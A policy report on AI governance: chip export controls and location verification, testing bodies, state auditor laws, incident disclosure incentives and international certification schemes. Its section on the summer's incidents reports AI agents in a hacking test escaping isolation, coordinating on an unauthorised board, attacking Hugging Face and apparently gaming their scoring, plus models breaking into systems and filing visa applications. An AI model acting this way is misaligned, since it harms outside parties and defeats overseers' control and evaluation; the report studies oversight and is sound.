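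Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a 2025 Financial Times investigation found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. At about $25,000 a chip, the price Burga's figures imply for an H100, that would be 40,000 chips, or 160,000 a year at the same rate. The true number was probably lower, because smugglers charge more and some of the chips were newer models. Still, the two estimates are similar in size.

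Prosecutions provide firmer evidence about individual cases but little about the total. In a November 2025 indictment, prosecutors alleged that a group sent about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The next month, prosecutors in Texas described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If prosecutors prove their case, the chips in that case alone would be worth several times the low end of Grunewald and Fist's estimate, which is about $250 million at $25,000 a chip.

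Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The prosecutions make that claim hard to accept. Nvidia also earns money from the sale whether or not the buyer later smuggles the chips, so the government has good reason not to rely on the company's assurances.

The bureau has few people to do its own checks. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald reported that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who visits a warehouse can confirm that the chips are there that day, but Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers often relabel chips and ship them on from a shell company, which then disappears.

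Insiders could help expose violations. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require the bureau to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which would be difficult without more staff.

AI models themselves can also provide evidence of violations. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation that the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The patterns are a sign of a violation, but they don't prove smuggling because they don't show where the chips were. A developer could have rented Blackwells in another country before the November rule.

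### Checking location by signal delay

Officials could find missing chips sooner if the chips regularly confirmed their location. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to respond to a message limits how far away it can be.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in southern Malaysia, and a trusted server in Singapore checks on it:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
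2. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of light to get the greatest possible distance.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after five milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip must be outside China. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, or it could be near Singapore on a congested network, so a slow answer can't verify that the chip is in China.

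A smuggler can delay an answer but not speed it up. A relay computer in Malaysia would not help, because it would still have to wait for the distant chip's signature. The smuggler would need to extract the chip's secret key and use it on a computer in Malaysia, which Burga thinks would be very difficult on a large scale.

Disconnecting the chip is much easier, and Burga argues that officials would at least know where to look if a chip went silent. But honest owners also disconnect chips, for repairs or to protect sensitive work. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 legitimate chips are silent in a given month, along with 500 smuggled ones. Two-thirds of the silent chips would be legitimate, so silence is a good reason for an inspection but not for an immediate ban.

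Even a perfect location check can't show how a chip is used. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it to train a military system. Location checks also identify only a broad area, tens to hundreds of miles across, so they can't show that a chip has moved to a different company in the same city.

### Chips that report or limit their own work

Some proposed hardware would directly address how chips are used. Burga describes metering, in which a chip records how much computing it has done without revealing the data. Combined records from thousands of chips might show that someone was training a very large model, but not whether it was for drug research or weapons design, since both can involve similar calculations.

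A chip could also require a renewable licence. It would perform a set amount of computation and then stop until it received a new digitally signed permission. This would greatly increase the seller's leverage, because excluding a buyer would eventually stop the licensed chips it already had, including any it had stockpiled. But foreign buyers would have to trust the United States not to switch off their data centres in an unrelated dispute, and many might choose a less powerful domestic chip instead.

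*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip that could prove what the chip had run or block prohibited work. To help two rival blocs trust the hardware, each bloc could build one of two such processors, and the chip would work only if both processors authorized it. Neither bloc could then use a secret weakness in its own processor to control the other's computers.

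An international body would also have to guard against tampering in the factory. If it thoroughly examined one device in every thousand, it would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If only 100 were compromised, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Inspections at this rate might be enough to enforce rules about large training runs, which need many chips, but a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

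Millions of existing chips lack this hardware, and a state could hoard them before an agreement began. New chips with built-in limits would matter more as the old ones became outdated, but this would take years.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks part of US export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and it allowed them to count existing security practices toward compliance, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

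Support for the act grew in November as politicians questioned Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over possible export violations. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the Trump administration had discussed the act and two related bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

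The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The choice matters because a chip's owner would struggle to fake a signal from the chip, but an inventory may be only another report that the owner writes.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia also argued in August 2025 that back doors and off switches would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, so its concern about losing customers was reasonable.

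The security objection is much stronger against an off switch than against a location check. Burga points out that the check needs only a brief exchange of signals containing no customer data, and that advanced chips already have the necessary features. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the method on H100s.

Nvidia has since weakened its own argument that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. The requirement should help track chips held by customers that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A smuggler could probably remove the software or never install it, so officials would still need to investigate chips that stopped reporting.

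## Standards bodies, audits and voluntary pledges in the United States

Someone outside an AI company has to look at its tests to judge whether it tested its models properly, because software that tracks the location of its chips can't show this. During 2026, the heads of the leading American developers proposed new bodies to review tests, California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors, and several companies promised to admit outside reviewers. The arrangements differ most in what a developer loses when a reviewer finds a problem.

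### Two plans for review before release

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the June executive order. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could cover models from any country, including those whose weights anyone can download.

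In the voluntary phase, a developer that refused or failed a review would lose only some prestige. Hassabis expects companies to value being called a "Frontier Lab", but the title would depend on how capable their models are, so a developer could behave badly and still keep it. In the compulsory phase, a model that failed would be shut out of the American market. The plan has no procedure for withdrawing approval from a model that passed and later proved dangerous, or for dealing with a developer that cheated. Its only provision for serious faults found after release is that developers would work with the body on them.

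FINRA has stronger powers. It can fine, suspend or expel a brokerage, and because nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it, expulsion usually ends the business. An AI body with similar powers could exclude a company as well as a model, so a developer could not avoid exclusion by replacing the model. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body and oversee it. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

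Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power to block AI releases. In an essay of 10 June, he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic published a framework with the essay, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under the framework, the government could block a release that failed the tests or reverse one that had already happened, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026) calls the proposal far more aggressive than most. OpenAI's own plan, published eight days earlier, proposed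 an evaluator that could not block releases.

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the three companies' chiefs all wanted outsiders to test models before release and a single US-led body to set standards. They still disagreed about how much power Washington should have. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs.

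The Commerce Department's letter led Amodei's company to switch off Fable 5 two days after his essay appeared. TechCentral argues that under Hassabis's plan, testers would first have checked the model against a published protocol, and the company would have fixed later faults through an agreed process. But the department would keep its export powers under the plan, so officials could still act outside it.

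Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued that bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. If compliance is voluntary, he says, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard" (quoted by TechCentral). A voluntary phase is still useful because making an untested examination compulsory would exclude some safe models by mistake. But Hassabis sets no date to end it, and the developers being examined would have some influence over whether the tests ever count as proven.

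The developers would also provide most of the money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this with credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose using only non-industry money to write the standards and spending the developers' money on shared testing equipment. They also point out that evaluators now see models at each company's discretion, one release at a time. An evaluator that wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to go easy on the current one.

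Under both plans, the main check comes at release, so a developer could use an untested model in house indefinitely. Nguyen and colleagues propose closing this gap by requiring companies to sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access, including access to undeployed systems. They also propose certifying a company's testing process and continuing to monitor it, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date.

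### What an audit earns in Illinois and California

Illinois enacted its law on the most advanced AI models in July 2026. It is the only one of the three states with such laws that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of very large models to hire an auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer met the law's main duties, which include following its own published safety framework, but does not have to judge whether that framework is adequate.

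The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer may require it to read documents on site and restrict its note-taking. The developer must publish the report and send it to the state within 30 days of receiving it, after removing trade secrets and other sensitive details.

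If the report shows that a developer broke its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. $1 million is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. No audit finding takes a model off the market. The Act's one condition of access is that, from January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in Illinois unless it has filed a statement about its ownership and contacts and paid a fee. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

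California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September. The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one, but those that do can pay it at market rates. If someone later sues over harm caused by the model, a proper audit of it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

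The first version of the bill offered a much bigger reward. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. Developers would have worked to keep this safe harbour, but they would also have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, leaving injured people to bear the losses from any mistakes. California was probably right to drop immunity because the science of testing is so immature, but the change left developers with little reason to pay for an audit.

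The other law requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register first, starting in 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not check their own work or have a relationship with the company that would impair their judgement. An earlier draft also banned them from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final text bans this only during the audit.

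| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No |
| Who pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer may | The audited company may |
| What does a good audit earn? | Proof that the developer met its duties | Evidence for use in court | A signed report |
| What follows a bad finding? | Publication with redactions, and perhaps a fine | Nothing automatic | The auditor recommends repairs to the company |
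| What can a bad auditor lose? | Nothing under the Act | Its designation | Its registration |

California has thus put its conditions of access on auditors, not developers. This might still improve developers' conduct if auditors feared losing their registration. But under AB 1405 the auditor gives its report to the audited company and does not have to tell the state what it found. Officials will learn about lax auditors mostly through complaints.

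### A year of California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and keep to them. Soon after it passed, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, tips and suspicion.

A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, takes a more favorable view. It treats the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose how they work, and the government checks the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. But the report leaves much of the checking for later. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks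 must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The report also recommends that the state strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the law has changed anyone's behaviour. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027.

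California and Illinois also define a critical safety incident narrowly, in almost the same words. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the Illinois law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An AI agent could therefore escape a test and break into another company's computers without its developer having to tell either state.

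### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions three times a year. It certified the auditors, limited how many plants each could audit and could bar those that filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors.

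In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated the measurements at a sample of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The remaining plants kept the old system, and the researchers independently measured pollution in both groups.

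Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors.

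The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Company auditing suggests that rechecking may help even without random assignment. American companies still choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, but since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a public board has inspected a sample of those audits.

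### Applying the results to AI

Under the laws in Illinois and California, developers choose and pay their own auditors, much as firms did under Gujarat's old system. The laws do contain rules on independence, and California can strike off a bad auditor. AI auditors may be more honest than the engineers in Gujarat, since some are non-profit organisations that depend on donors rather than fees, but even these need developers' permission to see models.

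Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest part to adopt. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, and the legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge. Random assignment would be harder because so few people can do the work. The later jobs of people who worked on the Carnegie report illustrate how small the field is. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Even with only three competent auditors, though, random assignment would stop a developer from picking the friendliest.

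A second team could recheck some of the auditors' work. If the developer keeps a copy of the model, the team can repeat a safety test months later and compare the results. It can't observe whether staff followed the security rules in the past, but it could read the same logs as the auditor if the developer kept them. An air pollution auditor checks emissions against exact limits, while an AI auditor compares a company's conduct with a framework the company wrote. Two honest auditors might disagree about whether the company kept a vague promise, so rechecks would mainly catch tests that nobody ran and records that auditors ignored.

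The plants cleaned up because the regulator could act on what the auditors found. An Illinois developer facing a possible $1 million fine has much less reason to change its behaviour, even if the audit is truthful. Better auditing would be more likely to catch violations, but the developer would still lose little when caught.

### The White House Accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that hired no auditor would not lose market access or any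 legal protection.

Earlier that month, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity, and the heads of several companies said that development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei announced Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and said his company would do the same.

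Embedded evaluators could see far more than the auditors in Illinois. They would be at the company all year and could learn about models it had no plans to release. They might also hear that a team had skipped a test, whereas a visiting auditor relies on the records the company has kept.

However, the pledge sets no penalty for what evaluators find. A company that disliked their conclusions could presumably end the arrangement, with some damage to its reputation. Unless someone other than the company appoints and pays the evaluators, they will also have the same reason to please it that the auditors in Gujarat had to please their clients.

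Altman told Fortune in September that he expected the leading companies to agree on a wider safety plan. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that it was unclear how anyone would monitor the pact's members. The companies also worry that an agreement between rivals to slow down could break antitrust law, and Amodei wrote that some forms of co-ordination would need government support. Each company can embed evaluators on its own, so antitrust law is no obstacle to that.

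Since then, the government has acted more visibly on incident reporting, through the White House's October demand, than on audits. Outsiders have a harder time telling how far Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, or on what terms.

State law could make such pledges more binding. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and Illinois will from 2028. A company that promised in its framework to host embedded evaluators could be fined for sending them away, so its lawyers might well advise making the promise outside the framework, such as in a blog post.

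### Who disclosed the summer's incidents

The most serious known incident of the summer began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test would score them.

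Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out four days later that the agents were probably its own. OpenAI then gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, enough access to publish their own findings in August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models, although some dated from as early as April.

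Anthropic told the US government in the autumn about its model's visa applications, soon after discovering them. OpenAI was less open about its models' contact with RubyGems in May, which it was required to report to the European Commission but did not.

The two companies' disclosures clearly had negative consequences for them. The European Commission's investigation began with incidents they had disclosed, and a US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It also said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety, although it might have had other reasons for the delay. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that its inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure.

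Investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November, four months after it admitted to the three break-ins. They may have decided that the incidents did little harm, or that its rivals were no safer. Either way, other developers would have learned that regulators react more strongly than investors to a disclosed failure.

Reputation is a poor guide to safety when developers control most of the evidence. Suppose one company has five incidents in a year and reports four of them, while another has 20 and also reports four. Customers and officials would see identical records, although the second company had four times as many incidents. If the first company reported all five, it would look worse than its rival.

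### Leniency for developers that report

A gatekeeper can encourage developers to report failures by penalising a disclosed failure less than a hidden one. If a hidden failure has a 20 per cent chance of coming to light and the penalty is then 10, hiding it costs 2 on average. A developer that cares only about money will therefore report the failure if the penalty for doing so is below 2. If the penalty is 10 either way, it will not report.

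In 1994, the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a discount for reporting failures need not weaken deterrence. If the penalty for a reported failure is 1.9, and a developer would expect to lose about 2 per failure without the discount, it has almost as much reason to run its tests carefully, and the gatekeeper learns about every failure.

There are reasons to be even more lenient. A developer often has to search its own logs to find a failure, and it will search less carefully if each one it finds brings a penalty. Other developers can learn from a failure only if someone describes it. In American aviation, the model for Amodei's agency, pilots have long been able to report their unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which cannot punish them. If the aviation regulator later learns of the violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty for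 a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

But complete forgiveness would remove the penalty for carelessness. A developer could run risky tests, report whatever escaped and carry on, leaving the victims to bear the damage. The US Environmental Protection Agency tries to avoid this by waiving most of the penalty for violations that companies find and report themselves, while reserving the right to recover the money they saved by breaking the rules. Similarly, if a developer saved time by skipping a safeguard, a gatekeeper in AI could delay the model's release by the same amount of time.

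Leniency also works badly when hidden failures rarely come to light. If the chance of exposure is 2 per cent instead of 20, the expected penalty for hiding a failure is only 0.2, and developers will stay quiet if the penalty for reporting is any larger. The gatekeeper will then receive almost no reports unless it forgives almost everything. Punishing concealment more heavily would help, but the state fines leave little room for that. In Illinois, the maximum fine for failing to report an incident is the same as for breaking the framework.

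Confidentiality also reduces the risk to developers of reporting incidents. California and Illinois keep incident reports out of the public record, so a developer can tell the state about a failure without telling its customers. Officials learn more as a result, but the company faces no reputational penalty. The states could partly offset this loss by publishing an account of each incident, without naming the company, once the developer had fixed the cause. Illinois plans to publish only combined figures, starting in 2029.

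How much leniency a company deserves for reporting an incident depends partly on whether others would have discovered it anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the July attack, so investigators would probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually, even if the company had not admitted it. Without Anthropic's report, the State Department might never have learned where the visa applications came from. If officials respond to that report by punishing Anthropic heavily, they are unlikely to hear about the next such case.

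Embedded evaluators would make it easier for the gatekeeper to be strict. If their presence raised the chance of a concealed failure being exposed from 2 per cent to 20 per cent, the gatekeeper could make the penalty for a reported failure ten times as large and developers would still have reason to report.

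## Proposals for international certification and treaties

Embedded evaluators and leniency for honest reports may help a government learn about the developers on its own territory, but they don't help with a developer abroad that admits no evaluators and reports no failures. A country with strict rules may also lose business to that developer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed addressing both problems by letting countries trade freely in AI only if they supervise their own developers well.

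### An organisation that certifies countries

Under the proposal, governments would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum standards and audit each country against them. It would certify countries, not companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and have a regulator able to enforce them.

The IAIO could not punish anyone itself. Member governments would use their own trade laws to bar goods made using AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips and models to uncertified countries.

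Trager and colleagues sketch what a country's regulator might have to do. It would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, companies that train large models, and every model trained with more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers would have to describe a model before training it, and data centres could not rent chips to unlicensed developers. The regulator would therefore learn about models that companies meant to use only in house.

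In the basic version of the plan, each member decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. Every member has a reason not to, because a ban hurts its own importers and other members might impose restrictions instead. In the strong version, a country must write the trade barriers into its own law before the IAIO certifies it. Customs officers would then apply them without any new political decision, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) notes that countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas they normally have to act together to enforce them.

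The strong version would reduce the temptation to forgive noncompliance, but Trager and colleagues expect it to be harder to launch. They also warn that if an important market left, others might follow until members fell back on the basic version or gave up altogether.

They support the link with trade by citing a 2022 review of research on treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to achieve their intended effects, and that enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to help. The success of trade treaties is weak support for the IAIO, because a treaty about trade differs from a safety treaty that uses trade as a threat. The finding on enforcement is more relevant.

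### What a certificate leaves unseen

An IAIO auditor would mostly examine a national regulator's laws, budget, staff, case files and penalties. Only the regulator would need to see the developers' code and training methods. An international inspector who learned how a leading company trains its models could take that knowledge back to their own country, and Trager and colleagues call the national regulator a "firewall" against such leaks. A country too small or poor to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly.

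The IAIO might still need some secret information to write good standards. For example, if a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold of 10^24 calculations becomes too high, but the developer's government may not want to explain why. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments brief a few trusted officials in private, or recommend a standard without giving the technical reason. They admit that other countries would find an unexplained recommendation less persuasive.

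A certificate would show that a country has a working regulator, but not that any particular developer followed the rules. If the regulator can't find out which models a company uses internally, an auditor who reads the regulator's files won't find out either. FATF's evaluators have the same difficulty with banks.

If a country lost its certificate, this would also hurt every developer there, including careful ones. That might lead them to lobby for a better regulator, but a careless company would bear only part of the harm from its own violation, so the main deterrent would have to come from its own government.

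The plan also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues argue that governments can agree on civilian rules sooner. But a government could move a sensitive project into a military programme, where neither the civilian regulator nor the IAIO would see it.

### Mexico's aviation downgrade

The IAIO's design is based most heavily on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic control, and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but national authorities can act on its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses other countries' oversight itself and can restrict their airlines if that oversight falls short.

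In May 2021, the FAA concluded that Mexico's aviation agency did not meet ICAO standards in several areas and lowered the country's rating from Category 1 to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight numbers, as Delta had done with its partner Aeroméxico.

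Mexico changed its aviation law and strengthened its aviation agency, with help from FAA experts over several visits. The FAA restored the higher rating in September 2023, after almost 28 months. Its conditions were forward-looking, and it imposed no fine for the earlier failings. The threat was credible because carrying it out did limited damage. Mexican airlines lost the chance to grow, but passengers kept their flights.

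The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in 2010, for about four months, so the first reforms either did not last or did not go far enough. The second downgrade restricted Mexican airlines regardless of their own safety records, while American airlines remained free to add flights to Mexico. A safety measure can therefore help domestic companies even if the regulator did not intend it to.

Countries that fail an audit often need help more than pressure. After ICAO found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved the problem. The IAIO would offer similar assistance.

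Trager and colleagues point out that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must account for much of this. Aviation auditors also have advantages that AI auditors lack. They can check pilots' licences and maintenance logs against detailed standards developed over decades, and a crash is hard to hide. The UK AI Security Institute has stated that tests cannot yet certify that an AI system is safe.

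### Getting countries to join and getting them to comply

Few countries can ignore international aviation standards, because their airlines need access to foreign airports. A new AI organisation would first have to persuade countries that membership was worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did this partly through trade restrictions. Members may not trade these chemicals with non-members, or import products that contain them, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's requirements anyway.

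Members also considered barring goods from non-members that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, largely because customs officers had no practical way to identify the goods. The IAIO's import ban would face the same problem, since a car designed with an unlicensed AI model looks like any other car. Trager and colleagues mention systems that track certified timber from forest to shop, but tracking every use of an AI model in a supply chain would be far harder. A ban on the models, or on services that run them, seems more realistic.

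In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that getting countries to join a treaty is harder than getting members to comply with it. No court can make a country join, and members can usually leave. A threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving can also deter it from the lesser offence of breaking the rules.

The argument that access to AI markets will keep governments in compliance assumes that other members notice violations. A government that can cheat in secret keeps the benefits of membership without complying, so it has no need to leave. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical the Montreal Protocol had banned, had risen for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China, which was a member. China acted against illegal producers and emissions fell. Scientists detected that violation by sampling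 the air, a method that cannot detect a secret training run.

The value of joining a trade regime also depends on how many others have joined. Suppose selling AI products to the whole world is worth 10 a year to a small country, and reaching half the world market is worth half as much. Meeting the standards costs 2 a year. If members and non-members stop trading AI products with each other, the country faces this choice:

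| Members' share of the world market | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 8 |
| 40% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 2 |

Countries do better outside the regime when its members hold less than 60 per cent of the market, and each departure makes membership less valuable for the rest. Above that share, each new member makes joining more attractive. If members with 70 per cent of the market lost one with 15 per cent, their share would fall to 55 per cent, and the remaining small countries would also have reason to leave. The exits that Trager and colleagues fear could spread in this way.

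A one-way barrier would be easier to sustain. If members refused to buy from outsiders but could still sell to them, a country would gain by joining once members held more than 20 per cent of the market. This assumes that outsiders would not retaliate. The example also leaves out any reduction in the risk from AI, because a country would get most of that benefit whether or not it joined.

The Montreal Protocol avoided starting too small by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, and later a fund that paid for the change. By 2009, every UN member had joined. The trade limits were only part of the reason, because manufacturers had also developed affordable substitutes. A country that gives up a more capable AI model may have no such substitute.

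### Iran's nuclear past and the broken bargain

A country that wants to join may already have broken the rules, or other governments may suspect that it has. In 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, published evidence that Iran had worked on designing a nuclear weapon. Iran denied this. In July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It also agreed to answer the agency's questions about its past nuclear activities by that autumn.

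The IAEA reported in December 2015 that Iran had coordinated work relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and had continued some of it until 2009. It found that the work had not gone beyond studies and acquiring some technical skills. It also said that Iran's alterations to a military site at Parchin had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. Iran did not admit to a weapons programme, but the agency's board closed the matter two weeks later.

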